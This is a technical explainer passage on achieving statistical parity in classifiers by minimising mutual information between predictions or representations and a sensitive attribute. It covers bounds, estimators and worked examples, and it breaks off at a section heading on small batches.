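# Training classifiers for statistical parity by minimising mutual information: variational bounds, decoders and the cost in accuracy

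## Statistical parity written as zero mutual information

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, is a fairness criterion that a classifier satisfies when every demographic group receives each decision at the same rate. For example, if a bank's software approves 30% of the men who apply for a loan, it must also approve 30% of the women. This means that the decision is independent of the group. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. A classifier therefore satisfies statistical parity exactly when the mutual information between its decision and the group is zero. Developers can use this quantity to measure how far a classifier is from parity, and can train towards parity by adding it to the loss that training already minimises.

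Suppose an employer uses a classifier to screen job applications. The classifier receives an input x for each applicant, which includes work history, test results and postcode. Records of past applicants also carry a label y, which is 1 if a recruiter judged the person suitable and 0 if not. The trained classifier uses x to compute a score, its estimate of the probability that y = 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the prediction ŷ is 1 and the applicant gets an interview; otherwise ŷ = 0. Many classifiers are neural networks, which first turn x into a vector of numbers, the representation z, and compute the score from z. The sensitive attribute s is the group label, such as sex or race, on which predictions should not depend. It may or may not be among the inputs. In lending, the label is repayment and the positive prediction is approval.

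Disputes over such software have reached the courts. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reports that a job applicant accuses the screening software of Workday, a business-software company, of shutting him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him. Statistical parity could not settle one man's complaint, because it concerns only rates across whole groups:

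P(ŷ = 1 | s = a) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = b) for all groups a and b.

With more than two possible predictions, the equality has to hold for each one. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) states the same condition in reverse, that the people who receive a positive (or negative) classification have the same demographic make-up as the population. The usual measure of failure is the parity gap, the absolute difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. For more than two groups, *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) uses the largest gap between any pair.

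### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value before anyone observes it:

H(s) = −Σ P(s) ln P(s),

where the sum runs over the possible values. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A two-valued variable has its highest entropy, ln 2 or about 0.693 nats, when both values are equally likely. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.673 nats, and a certainty has none. Conditional entropy, H(ŷ | s), is the uncertainty about ŷ that remains on average once s is known: the entropy of ŷ within each group, weighted by the group's share of the population.

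The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same values:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)].

It is the average, over values drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much likelier P makes each value than Q does. Duchi, in *Lexture Notes on Statistics and Information Theory*, calls it much more fundamental than entropy and defines mutual information through it, as the divergence between the actual joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent:

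I(ŷ;s) = KL(P(ŷ,s) ‖ P(ŷ)P(s)) = Σ P(ŷ,s) ln [P(ŷ,s) / (P(ŷ)P(s))].

The mutual information between the decision ŷ and the group s can be written as a difference of entropies, either I(ŷ;s) = H(ŷ) − H(ŷ | s) or I(ŷ;s) = H(s) − H(s | ŷ). It is symmetric, so the decision reveals as much about the group as the group does about the decision.

Conditional mutual information is the same quantity inside each stratum of some further variable w, averaged over the strata:

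I(ŷ;s | w) = Σ P(w) I(ŷ;s | w = that value).

The chain rule gives I(ŷ; s,w) = I(ŷ;w) + I(ŷ;s | w). The total information in s and w about the decision ŷ is the information in w alone plus the information s adds once w is known.

### Why zero means parity

Statistical parity holds exactly when I(ŷ;s) = 0. *INFOFAIR* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) states this as a lemma and omits the proof, which takes only a few lines.

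If parity holds, then P(ŷ | s) = P(ŷ) in every group, so P(ŷ,s) = P(ŷ)P(s). Every ratio inside the logarithm is then 1, so every term in the sum is 0 and the mutual information is 0.

Now suppose I(ŷ;s) = 0. For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Let t be the inverted ratio P(ŷ)P(s) / P(ŷ,s), and average both sides over the joint distribution:

−I(ŷ;s) = Σ P(ŷ,s) ln t ≤ Σ P(ŷ,s)(t − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

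Mutual information is therefore never negative, and it can be zero only if t = 1 in every cell that occurs. The values of P(ŷ)P(s) in those cells then sum to 1, which leaves zero for every other cell, so P(ŷ,s) = P(ŷ)P(s) throughout. Dividing by P(s) gives P(ŷ | s) = P(ŷ), which is parity. The same argument holds for more than two groups or predictions.

### A running example

Suppose that half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and that the classifier invites 60% of group A and 40% of group B. As shares of all applicants:

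| | Invited | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Group B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The parity gap is 0.2. Overall the classifier invites half the applicants, so H(ŷ) = ln 2 = 0.6931. Within either group the split is 60/40, so H(ŷ | s) = −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.6730. The difference is

I(ŷ;s) = 0.6931 − 0.6730 ≈ 0.020 nats.

Computing the mutual information cell by cell from its definition gives the same answer. Under independence each cell would hold 0.25. Two cells hold 1.2 times that and two hold 0.8 times that, so the sum is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020.

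The same number also measures how much a decision reveals about an applicant's group. Before seeing the decision, an onlooker can guess the group no better than by tossing a coin. Afterwards the odds are 60 to 40, which removes about 3% of the uncertainty. Mutual information this small can accompany a large gap between groups. Here, one group's invitation rate is only two thirds of the other's, well short of the four-fifths ratio that Kang and colleagues cite as the disparate-impact standard.

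### Why not simply use correlation, or delete the attribute?

In the running example, correlation would have been enough to detect a departure from statistical parity. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, Pearson's correlation coefficient is zero exactly when the rates are equal; here it is 0.2. With more than two groups or more than two possible decisions, zero correlation no longer guarantees parity.

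A score can have zero correlation with group membership and still violate statistical parity. For example, in two groups of equal size, every applicant in group A might score 0.5, while half of group B score 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so the correlation is zero, but each score identifies the group with certainty, so the mutual information is ln 2, the highest possible value here. An employer with a threshold of 0.6 would invite nobody from group A and half of group B. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) makes the general point that equal averages amount to parity for a binary decision but not for a continuous score. When the attribute has three values, correlation can miss a disparity even in binary decisions. If a classifier invites 30% of the young, 60% of the middle-aged and 30% of the old, in age groups of equal size coded 1,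 2 and 3, the correlation between age group and decision is zero.

Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, criticise several earlier fairness penalties on this ground, and add that correlation compares only pairs of variables, so it misses the joint effects of several attributes. They propose distance covariance, which, like mutual information, detects nonlinear dependence. The particular advantage of mutual information is its algebraic properties, especially the chain rule.

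Deleting s from the inputs is the older idea, and it fails for a different reason, which is that other inputs can stand in for s. Suppose a lender's model receives the applicant's home district but not their group, and approves everyone from the north of the city and nobody from the south. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B live in the north, the approval rates are 60% and 40%. These are the rates in the running example, so the mutual information is again 0.020 nats, even though the model has no access to s. Dwork and colleagues call such a stand-in a redundant encoding. They list redlining, the denial of financial services to particular neighbourhoods, as a well-known form of discrimination by this route, and they doubt that "fairness through blindness" can work once a system draws on months or years of someone's online activity. Group membership may then be spread across the whole history,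 with no single field to delete.

A mutual-information penalty acts on the model's predictions instead, so it applies however information about the group reaches them. The developer needs s in the training data to compute the penalty, but the finished model does not need it as an input. Lee and colleagues, whose penalty also requires s only during training, give the example of insurance in the European Union, where insurers may not use gender to set prices.

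### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to make an average loss L as small as possible. For classifiers L is usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, averaged over people. The penalised version is

minimise L + λ · I(ŷ;s),

where λ ≥ 0 is the penalty weight. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the minimum moves towards classifiers whose predictions carry less information about the group.

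Cross-entropy in natural logarithms is also measured in nats, so λ sets how many nats of extra cross-entropy offset a one-nat reduction in mutual information. Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.400 and the 60/40 rates of the running example, and another has a loss of 0.410 and exact parity. The unequal classifier has the lower objective when 0.020λ is less than 0.010, which means λ below about 0.5. Above that, the equal classifier has the lower objective. Choosing λ is a judgement about how much predictive loss a given reduction in dependence is worth, and the mathematics does not settle it.

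In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network with this objective on Adult, a standard dataset of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They split people into eight groups by sex, race and family status, each with two values. Without a penalty, the mutual information was only 0.0037, even though the rates of positive predictions for some pairs of groups differed by more than 0.2. Mutual information can be low despite such gaps because it weights each group by its size, and the smallest groups held about 2% of the people. Keeping every pair within 0.2 required a penalty weight of at least about 0.16.

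One can also set a tolerance ε in advance and require I(ŷ;s) ≤ ε. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) calls this constraint "mutual-information demographic parity" and bounds how far parity in the training sample can fail to carry over to the population. In either form, mutual information can be hard to estimate because it is a property of the whole distribution, unlike the loss, which can be computed separately for each applicant.

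### Penalising the prediction or the representation

A developer can apply the penalty to ŷ or, further upstream, to the representation z. The data processing inequality relates the two choices. It assumes that the classifier computes ŷ from z alone, perhaps with some random noise, so that once z is known the group says nothing more about the decision: I(ŷ;s | z) = 0. The chain rule gives two ways of writing what z and ŷ jointly reveal about s:

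I(z;s) + I(ŷ;s | z) = I(ŷ;s) + I(z;s | ŷ).

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Hence

I(ŷ;s) ≤ I(z;s).

No computation on z can add information about the group that z did not already contain. A limit on I(z;s) therefore applies to every classifier later built on z, even if its builder wants to discriminate. This matters when one organisation prepares the data and others use it, which is the case Gupta and colleagues consider. They also warn that the inequality alone does not bound the parity gap, and that linking it to the gap requires a separate theorem.

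Requiring I(z;s) = 0 guarantees parity for every classifier that uses only z, but it can be stricter than a particular classifier needs. Let z consist of a test score that is independent of the group and a second number that is the group label, and let the classifier use only the test score. Its predictions ŷ satisfy parity, while I(z;s) equals the entropy of s. A penalty on I(z;s) would force a change to z that this classifier does not need. Penalising I(ŷ;s) instead imposes no more than parity requires, which suits a single classifier with a known use, but it does not ensure parity for other classifiers that people later train on z.

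The inequality also applies to the step from score to decision. If the scores are independent of the group, so are the decisions made by applying any single threshold to everyone. Using different thresholds for different groups breaks the inequality's assumption, because the decision then depends on s directly as well as through the score.

### Several attributes at once

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a population in which sex and race are independent and evenly split, and a classifier that accepts black men and white women and nobody else. The acceptance rates are:

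| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier's positive rate is 50% for each sex and 50% for each race. Its decisions therefore have zero mutual information with either attribute, and a training penalty equal to the sum of the two terms would not change it. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, and in their experiments standard learning methods produced similar violations on real datasets.

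The repair is to treat the attributes as one joint variable with four values, s = (sex, race), which Kang and colleagues call a vectorised sensitive attribute. The chain rule makes the hidden part visible:

I(ŷ; sex, race) = I(ŷ; sex) + I(ŷ; race | sex) = 0 + ln 2.

Race alone gives no information about the decision, but race and sex together determine it. If the classifier instead accepted 60% of black men and white women and 40% of everyone else, separate audits by sex and by race would still find perfect parity, but the mutual information between the decision and the two attributes jointly would be 0.020 nats.

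Parity for the joint variable implies parity for each attribute in it. Both terms in the chain rule are non-negative, so if their sum is zero, I(ŷ; sex) is also zero. Expanding with race first shows the same for I(ŷ; race). A developer who has trained for parity on the full combination does not need to retrain for any subset.

The objective stays the same, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, some of which may have no members in the training data. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) notes that this growth reduces the statistical power that made comparisons between groups attractive.

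## What a small amount of mutual information guarantees

Training with a mutual-information penalty rarely reduces the mutual information to exactly zero, and the parity gap that the remaining amount allows depends on the sizes of the groups. If two groups are equally large, a mutual information of 0.02 nats rules out any gap above 0.2. If one group makes up only 2% of the population, a classifier can reject every member of that group and still stay below 0.02 nats.

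### From nats to a parity gap

Pinsker's inequality relates the KL divergence between two distributions to the differences between their probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ ½ (Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|)².

If a yes-or-no prediction is positive with probability p under P and q under Q, both absolute differences equal |p − q|, so the right-hand side is 2(p − q)².

Suppose one group has share π of the population and the other 1 − π. The definition of mutual information can be rearranged into an average over groups, in which each term compares the predictions within a group to the predictions overall:

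I(ŷ;s) = π KL(first group ‖ overall) + (1 − π) KL(second group ‖ overall).

The overall rate of positive predictions lies between the two groups' rates, closer to that of the larger group. The first group's rate differs from it by (1 − π) times the parity gap, and the second group's by π times the gap. Applying Pinsker's inequality to both terms gives

I(ŷ;s) ≥ 2π(1 − π)²gap² + 2(1 − π)π²gap² = 2π(1 − π)gap².

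Solving for the gap turns this into a guarantee:

gap ≤ √[ I(ŷ;s) / (2π(1 − π)) ].

In the running example π is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, so the lower bound is 2 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.0200 nats. The actual mutual information is 0.0201 nats, so the bound is nearly tight.

The inequality is much looser when positive predictions are rare. If an employer invites 2% of one group and nobody from another of the same size, the mutual information is 0.0070 nats. The formula then bounds the gap at 0.12, which is valid but six times the actual gap of 0.02. The bound also covers only the difference between rates, which can be small even when, as here, one group is never invited.

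The bound depends on the square of the gap, so halving the permitted gap divides the permitted mutual information by four. For two equal groups, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires mutual information of at most 0.005 nats, and a gap of at most 0.01 requires at most 0.00005 nats.

### Small minorities

The factor π(1 − π) shrinks as the smaller group gets smaller. Only the group sizes vary in the table; the rates are those of the running example, 60% for the larger group and 40% for the smaller.

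| Share of the smaller group | Mutual information at 60/40 rates | Largest gap the bound allows at 0.02 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0201 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.0129 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.0073 | 0.33 |
| 2% | 0.0016 | 0.71 |

With a 2% minority, the same treatment of individuals produces less than a tenth of the mutual information. Even if the classifier rejects the whole minority while still accepting 60% of the majority, the mutual information is only 0.018 nats, less than in the running example. A penalty weight that works well for two equal groups may therefore do almost nothing for a small minority.

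With more than two groups, the same derivation applies to any pair of them. If their shares are π₁ and π₂, then

I(ŷ;s) ≥ 2 · π₁π₂ / (π₁ + π₂) · gap².

Between two groups of 2% each, the 0.0037 nats that Monnier and colleagues measured on Adult leaves room for a gap of 0.43.

Zheng and Li (2022), in *InfoCensor*, respond to the problem by computing the quantity as if all groups were equally large. With |S| groups, their measure is

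I_u(ŷ;s) = (1/|S|) Σ KL( P(ŷ | s) ‖ P(ŷ) ),

where the sum runs over the groups. The 60/40 rates then give 0.0201 nats whatever the real size of the minority, provided that the overall distribution P(ŷ) also weights the groups equally. Their theorem bounds how far each group can deviate from the overall predictions:

Σ |P(ŷ | s) − P(ŷ)| ≤ √( 2|S| · I_u(ŷ;s) ) for every group s,

where the sum runs over the possible predictions. The proof takes two steps. No divergence is negative, so each group's own divergence is at most |S| times the average, and Pinsker's inequality converts that divergence into a difference in probabilities.

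In the running example, the theorem limits the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate to 0.14, while the true difference is 0.10. The bound is loose partly because the proof discards the other group's divergence. Keeping both divergences, as in the derivation above, gives a gap of at most √(|S| · I_u) between any two groups. With eight groups, an I_u of at most 0.005 nats therefore guarantees a gap of at most 0.2, however small the smallest group is.

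The corrected quantity no longer measures how much a decision reveals about group membership in the real population. An onlooker who knows that only 2% of applicants belong to the minority learns very little from a single rejection, so ordinary mutual information should be small. That may be the relevant measure for privacy. Statistical parity compares rates between groups regardless of their size, so equal weights suit it better.

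Dividing mutual information by the entropy of the predictions does not solve the problem. Monnier and colleagues suggest this normalisation for comparing different fairness criteria, because the raw values do not share a common scale. The ratio is 2.9% in the running example and 0.24% with the 2% minority, so the disparity remains hidden.

### Guarantees for every classifier built on a representation

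A developer who publishes a representation z cannot measure the gap of classifiers that do not exist yet. The data processing inequality limits how much information about the group their predictions can carry, but not how far their rates can differ. Researchers had nevertheless penalised I(z;s) as a stand-in for parity, on the intuition that both measure dependence. Gupta and colleagues supplied the missing link with a theorem for two groups. For any decision procedure that uses only z,

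I(z;s) ≥ g(π, gap),

where g increases strictly with the gap. Each value of I(z;s) therefore sets a ceiling on the gap of every such procedure.

Their proof compares the distributions of z in the two groups. A classifier can treat the groups differently only to the extent that these distributions differ, so the total difference between them, V = ∫ |p(z | s = 1) − p(z | s = 0)| dz, limits the gap. A sharpened form of Pinsker's inequality then converts V into mutual information. The resulting function is

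g(π, gap) = (1 − π) f(π · gap) + π f((1 − π) · gap),

with

f(V) = max{ ln[(2 + V)/(2 − V)] − 2V/(2 + V), V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288 }.

For small gaps f(V) is close to V²/2, which makes g about ½π(1 − π)gap². That is four times weaker than the bound derived above. The proof uses the fact that the gap is at most V, but the gap is in fact at most V/2. Wherever one group's distribution is higher, the other's must be lower elsewhere by the same total amount, and a classifier can profit from only one side of the difference. At 0.0201 nats and equal group sizes, g allows a gap of 0.40. Combining the data processing inequality with Pinsker's inequality gives 0.20:

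I(z;s) ≥ I(ŷ;s) ≥ 2π(1 − π)gap².

The loss is larger with several groups, where Gupta and colleagues prove I(z;s) ≥ f(α · gap), with α the share of the smallest group. If α is 2%, this bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.2 only if I(z;s) is below 0.000008 nats. The formula for pairs of groups gives the same guarantee below 0.0008 nats, even if each group in the pair has a share of only 2%.

Even the sharper version can overstate the possible gap, because mutual information can be the same for weak evidence about everyone and conclusive evidence about a few people. Suppose there are two equal groups, and z reveals group membership with certainty for 10% of people and nothing about the rest. Then I(z;s) is a tenth of ln 2, or 0.069 nats, and the bound allows a gap of 0.37. The largest gap a classifier using z can produce is 0.10, by accepting everyone z identifies as a member of one group and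 nobody else.

### Scores and decisions

A guarantee covers only the variable whose mutual information the developer has limited. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* distinguishes "strong" parity, in which the score is independent of the group, from "weak" parity, in which only the decision is. Strong parity implies weak parity, but not the reverse. Suppose an employer interviews applicants who score above 0.5, and half of each group does, with those in group A scoring 0.6 and those in group B scoring 0.9. The two groups have equal interview rates. If the employer later has fewer vacancies and raises the threshold to 0.7, nobody from group A gets an interview.

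Equal average scores guarantee neither kind. Take two groups of equal size and a threshold of 0.5:

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% score 0.60 | 40% score 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Group B | 40% score 0.80 | 60% score 0.30 | 0.50 |

The averages match exactly, but the invitation rates are the 60% and 40% of the running example.

The penalty of Monnier and colleagues uses the average predicted probability in each group as that group's rate. In this example, the penalty would be zero, so it would not change the classifier during training. Zero would be correct if the employer invited each applicant at random with a probability equal to their score, but not if the employer applied a threshold. Zheng and Li's estimator avoids this error by approximating the decisions themselves.

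*Retiring ΔDP* (2023) criticises both common measures, the gap in average scores and the gap in decisions at one threshold, because a model can do well on them while its scores still depend on the group. One of its proposed replacements is the area between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. This area equals the parity gap averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and is zero only if the groups have equal rates at every threshold. It is 0.16 in the table above.

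Limiting the mutual information between the full score and the group has a similar effect, because the bound on the gap then holds at every threshold shared by all groups.

### From the training sample to the population

The inequalities so far assume that the mutual information is known. In practice the developer measures it on a sample, often the one used for training, and a model can satisfy parity there without satisfying it on new people. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) derives bounds on this discrepancy and finds that it varies with how strongly the model depends on its training sample and how unequal the groups are in size.

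*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* has a version that is easy to evaluate. Let n be the number of people in the training sample, and κ an upper limit on the mutual information between the trained model and that sample's inputs and group labels. The average difference between the parity gap in the sample and in the population is then at most

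(1/π + 1/(1 − π)) · √[ (κ + ln 2) / (2n) ].

Suppose this must not exceed 0.05. In the most favourable case, the model has learned nothing from the sample and κ is zero. The sample must then contain about 2,200 people if the two groups are equal in size, or about 360,000 if one group is a 2% minority. If the model has learned 100 nats of information from its sample, even equal groups require about 320,000 people. A small I(ŷ;s) does not keep κ small, because a model can memorise its training inputs while its predictions reveal little about anyone's group.

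The paper also bounds the error in the mutual information, but much less tightly. With 10,000 people, two equal groups and κ = 0, the parity gap in the sample is off by at most 0.024 on average. The corresponding bound for mutual information is 0.20 nats, ten times the mutual information in the running example. A developer who wants to certify a classifier will therefore usually do better to test the gap directly.

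### A guarantee with stated confidence

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, do this for representations, with a method they call FRG. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap ε and a permitted failure probability δ. FRG then works as follows:

1. It sets aside part of the data for a final test, 10% of the training set in the experiments.
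2. On the rest it trains a representation that keeps as much information about the input as possible, subject to a prediction that the representation will pass the test. A safety margin makes this prediction deliberately cautious.
3. It trains an attribute decoder, a model that guesses s from z, to stand for the most discriminatory classifier anyone could build.
4. It applies the decoder to the data set aside, computes a confidence interval for the difference between the two groups' rates, and takes the end of the interval further from zero. If that is at most ε in absolute value, FRG releases the representation. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

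The decoder can do this because, for two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, the gap equals |Cov(ŷ,s)| / Var(s). In the running example this is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. The variance of s is fixed, so the gap is largest for the classifier whose predictions covary most with the group, in either direction.

The test compares pairs of people, one from each group. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, δ is 0.1, and the decoder's rates for the two groups are near one half and differ by 0.05. Student's t-test adds a margin of about 0.037, so the representation passes at ε = 0.10 and fails at ε = 0.08. After a failure, FRG does not try another candidate on the same data, because with enough attempts an unfair one would pass by luck.

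The confidence level refers to repeated runs of the whole procedure on fresh data, counting a run that returns nothing as a success. It is not the probability that a passing representation is fair. If the second step produced only unfair candidates, up to 10% of them could still pass at δ = 0.1, and every released representation would be unfair.

The guarantee assumes that the data are independent draws from the population in which people will use the representation, that the sample is large enough for the t-test's normal approximation, and that the decoder is the best possible. Hoeffding's inequality would remove the sample-size condition, but in the example it doubles the margin to 0.077, and Luo and colleagues found it too conservative on their datasets. The third assumption is the hardest to check. A trained network only approximates the best decoder, and the stated confidence does not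 cover a later classifier that extracts more information about the group.

Luo and colleagues tested FRG on Adult, health-insurance records and Californian census data, with δ = 0.1 and 20 training sets for each setting. The gap stayed within ε in at least 90% of runs, and FRG returned a representation in at least 90%. Most of the six competing methods, including that of Gupta and colleagues, exceeded ε in more than 10% of runs in some settings, even though they had been tuned to stay within it on validation data. Failures were most common when ε was small and when the later classifier was trained to predict the sensitive attribute. Twenty runs are few for checking a 10% failure rate, since a method that never failed in them could still have a true failure rate of 14%.

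Under the very strict requirements of ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01 on Adult, FRG found no solution with a small safety margin. It found solutions with larger margins, but the resulting classifiers ranked a random high earner above a random low earner at most 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A mutual-information test could avoid the assumption about the decoder, since Gupta and colleagues' theorem already covers every classifier. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023), a forerunner of FRG, uses such a test. It releases a representation only if, with the stated confidence, an upper bound on I(z;s) is below g(π, ε). Luo and colleagues tried this version on Adult with ε = 0.2, for which g is 0.0044 nats. They found that the gaps stayed near zero, far below the allowed 0.2, and that the predictions were correspondingly poor, and they judged the method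 impractical.

Part of that slack comes from the factor of four in g. The sharper inequality would set the threshold at 0.018 nats. Luo and colleagues also point to a representation in Gupta and colleagues' results with a gap of about 0.15 and about 0.035 nats of mutual information. For that gap, the threshold is 0.0025 nats under g and 0.010 under the sharper inequality, which is still 3.5 times too strict by this comparison. The comparison may somewhat overstate the slack, because the classifier that produced the 0.15 gap was trained to predict income, and one trained to discriminate might have produced a larger gap from the same representation.

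## When the mutual information can be computed and when it cannot

The mutual information that defines statistical parity, I(ŷ;s), is easy to compute when the decision and the attribute are both discrete. It is then a finite sum with one term for each combination of decision and group. The running example has four terms, and a yes-or-no decision with eight groups has sixteen. Counting how often each combination occurs in the data and putting the frequencies into the formula gives the plug-in estimate. In practice, hard decisions provide no gradient for training, and small batches make the estimate too high. Researchers often call mutual information intractable, which is true for high-dimensional representations, whose densities are unknown, and for generated text, where the sum has too many terms.

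### Why decisions have no gradient

At each step of gradient descent, training computes how the loss would change if each of the neural network's parameters changed slightly, then adjusts the parameters to lower it. A slight change in a parameter moves every applicant's score a little, but it alters a decision only if a score crosses the threshold. Usually none does, so the selection rates and the mutual information stay unchanged. Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues (2026), in *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation*, show that its gradient is therefore zero except where an applicant's score equals the threshold, where it is undefined. Zheng and Li call the direct optimisation of I(ŷ;s) intractable for the same reason.

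Some search methods, such as genetic algorithms, need no gradient, but they must run the whole dataset through every candidate model in every generation. Most developers instead replace the decision with a smooth function.

### Soft counts from predicted probabilities

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, let each person count fractionally. An applicant with a score of 0.7 adds 0.7 to their group's invitations and 0.3 to its rejections. The estimated rate for a group, P̂(ŷ = 1 | s), is then the average score of its members, and the overall rate P̂(ŷ = 1) is the average score of everyone. Both change smoothly with the model's parameters. The penalty, which they call the Prejudice Remover, is

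R = Σᵢ Σ_y P(y | xᵢ,sᵢ) ln [ P̂(y | sᵢ) / P̂(y) ],

where i runs over the people in the training data and y over the possible predictions. Collecting the terms for each group turns this into n times the mutual information of the table of soft counts, where n is the number of people.

The averages approximate each group's exact rate, which is the average score over everyone who could belong to the group. Computing that rate requires the distribution of x within the group, which is unknown. An earlier version of the method avoided the sum over people by computing a single score for the group's average applicant, but Kamishima and colleagues report that this gave poor approximations, because the score is a curved function of the inputs. In logistic regression, the score is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose a is −1 for 80% of a group and 4 for the rest. The average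 applicant has a = 0 and a score of 0.50, but the group's average score is 0.41.

Kamishima and colleagues applied the penalty to logistic regression with separate weights for each group, so their trained model, unlike later ones, needs the applicant's group as an input.

Monnier and colleagues fill the table in the same way, from whatever batch of people training is processing:

P̃(s,ŷ) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{sᵢ = s} P(ŷ | xᵢ),

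where N is the batch size and 1{sᵢ = s} is 1 for members of group s and 0 for everyone else. They put this table into the ordinary formula for mutual information. They describe their approximation as different from the Prejudice Remover's, but on the same people their penalty equals R/n exactly. What they add is the use of joint groups and of more than two possible predictions. They chose counting over trained estimators to save computation and to avoid the underestimates and instability that lower bounds can bring.

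*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) uses soft counts for a different criterion, separation, which requires equal prediction rates across groups among people with the same true label. Xu computes the same table once for each label and averages the results. Xu argues that adversaries and variational bounds are unnecessary whenever the label and the attribute are discrete. The method also divides the loss and the penalty by the size of their gradients, so that neither dominates just because of its scale.

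Soft counts describe decisions drawn at random with the score as the probability, so they can miss a difference between thresholded decisions, as the comparison of scores and decisions showed. Incremona and colleagues, who start from the same soft counts, claim that the soft value is never above the hard one. In a counterexample, two groups are the same size, everyone in group A scores 0.1 and everyone in group B scores 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, nobody gets an interview, so the decisions have zero mutual information with the group, but the soft counts give 0.063 nats.

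The randomised and thresholded decisions are each computed directly from the score, so the data processing inequality does not establish which has more mutual information with the protected attribute. Their argument applies the inequality as if the randomised decision were a noisy copy of the thresholded one. A penalty on soft counts can therefore also reduce accuracy to remove a disparity that the thresholded decisions do not have.

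### Gumbel-softmax samples

Zheng and Li replace the fractional counts with nearly whole ones, using a device called the Gumbel-softmax. For each possible prediction k, it takes the logarithm of the predicted probability π_k and adds random noise g_k = −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The prediction with the largest total is then k with probability exactly π_k. Choosing the largest total has no gradient either, so the device uses a smooth version of the choice:

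c_k = exp((ln π_k + g_k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a definite choice. Zheng and Li set it to 0.1, so most draws give one prediction a value near 1 and the others values near 0. The noise does not depend on the model's parameters, so gradients pass through the formula. Averaging the c_k within each group gives the rates for their equally weighted version of I(ŷ;s).

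Zheng and Li intend c to approximate the model's actual decision, which is the prediction with the highest probability. With the noise included, c approximates a random draw. For an applicant with a score of 0.7, c is near 1 in about 70% of draws and near 0 in the rest, although the classifier would always invite them. Over many people the averages approach the soft counts, so the Gumbel-softmax, like the soft counts, misses disparities that appear only after thresholding.

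Without the noise, the estimate would reflect differences in invitation rates even between groups with the same average score. A temperature of 0.1 would then sharpen a score of 0.60 to 0.98 and a score of 0.35 to 0.002. In the earlier example, both groups had an average score of 0.50, but their invitation rates were 60% and 40%. Their sharpened scores average 0.59 and 0.40, which gives a mutual information of 0.018 nats, close to the true 0.020. However, the training signal would be weak, because people whose scores lie far from the threshold hardly affect the gradient.

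### Kernel smoothing and Monte Carlo dropout

Incremona and colleagues add two refinements to soft counts. They write each group's rate as a sum over distinct inputs x, weighted by how often each x occurs in the group, and they worry that these frequencies are unreliable when x has many features. Their synthetic dataset has ten features with about a trillion possible combinations and only 50,000 records. Kernel smoothing spreads each record's count over similar records:

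ñ(x,s) = Σᵢ K(x,xᵢ) 1{sᵢ = s},

where K shrinks as the number of differing features grows. In their experiments, each sum includes only the eight nearest records.

Rare inputs are not a problem for this penalty, however. It depends on the frequencies only through the sum of scores within each group, and that sum is the same whether every x occurs once or a thousand times. Without smoothing, the formula reduces to the average scores of Kamishima and colleagues, which are reliable once each group has enough members. Smoothing changes those averages by giving one person's score some of the weight of their neighbours, including neighbours from other groups, which can blur a real difference between groups.

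The other refinement deals with overconfident scores. Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each pass, 20% in these experiments, so repeated passes give different scores for the same person. Incremona and colleagues compute the penalty on each of ten passes and average the results. Mutual information is a convex function of the groups' rates, so this average is at least as large as the mutual information of the averaged scores. If one pass gives average scores of 0.6 and 0.4 and the next gives 0.4 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.020 nats even though the averaged scores are equal. They conclude that the penalty never underestimates dependence. That holds for randomised decisions, but the deployed classifier thresholds the averaged score, and the inequality does not cover thresholding.

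### How small batches mislead

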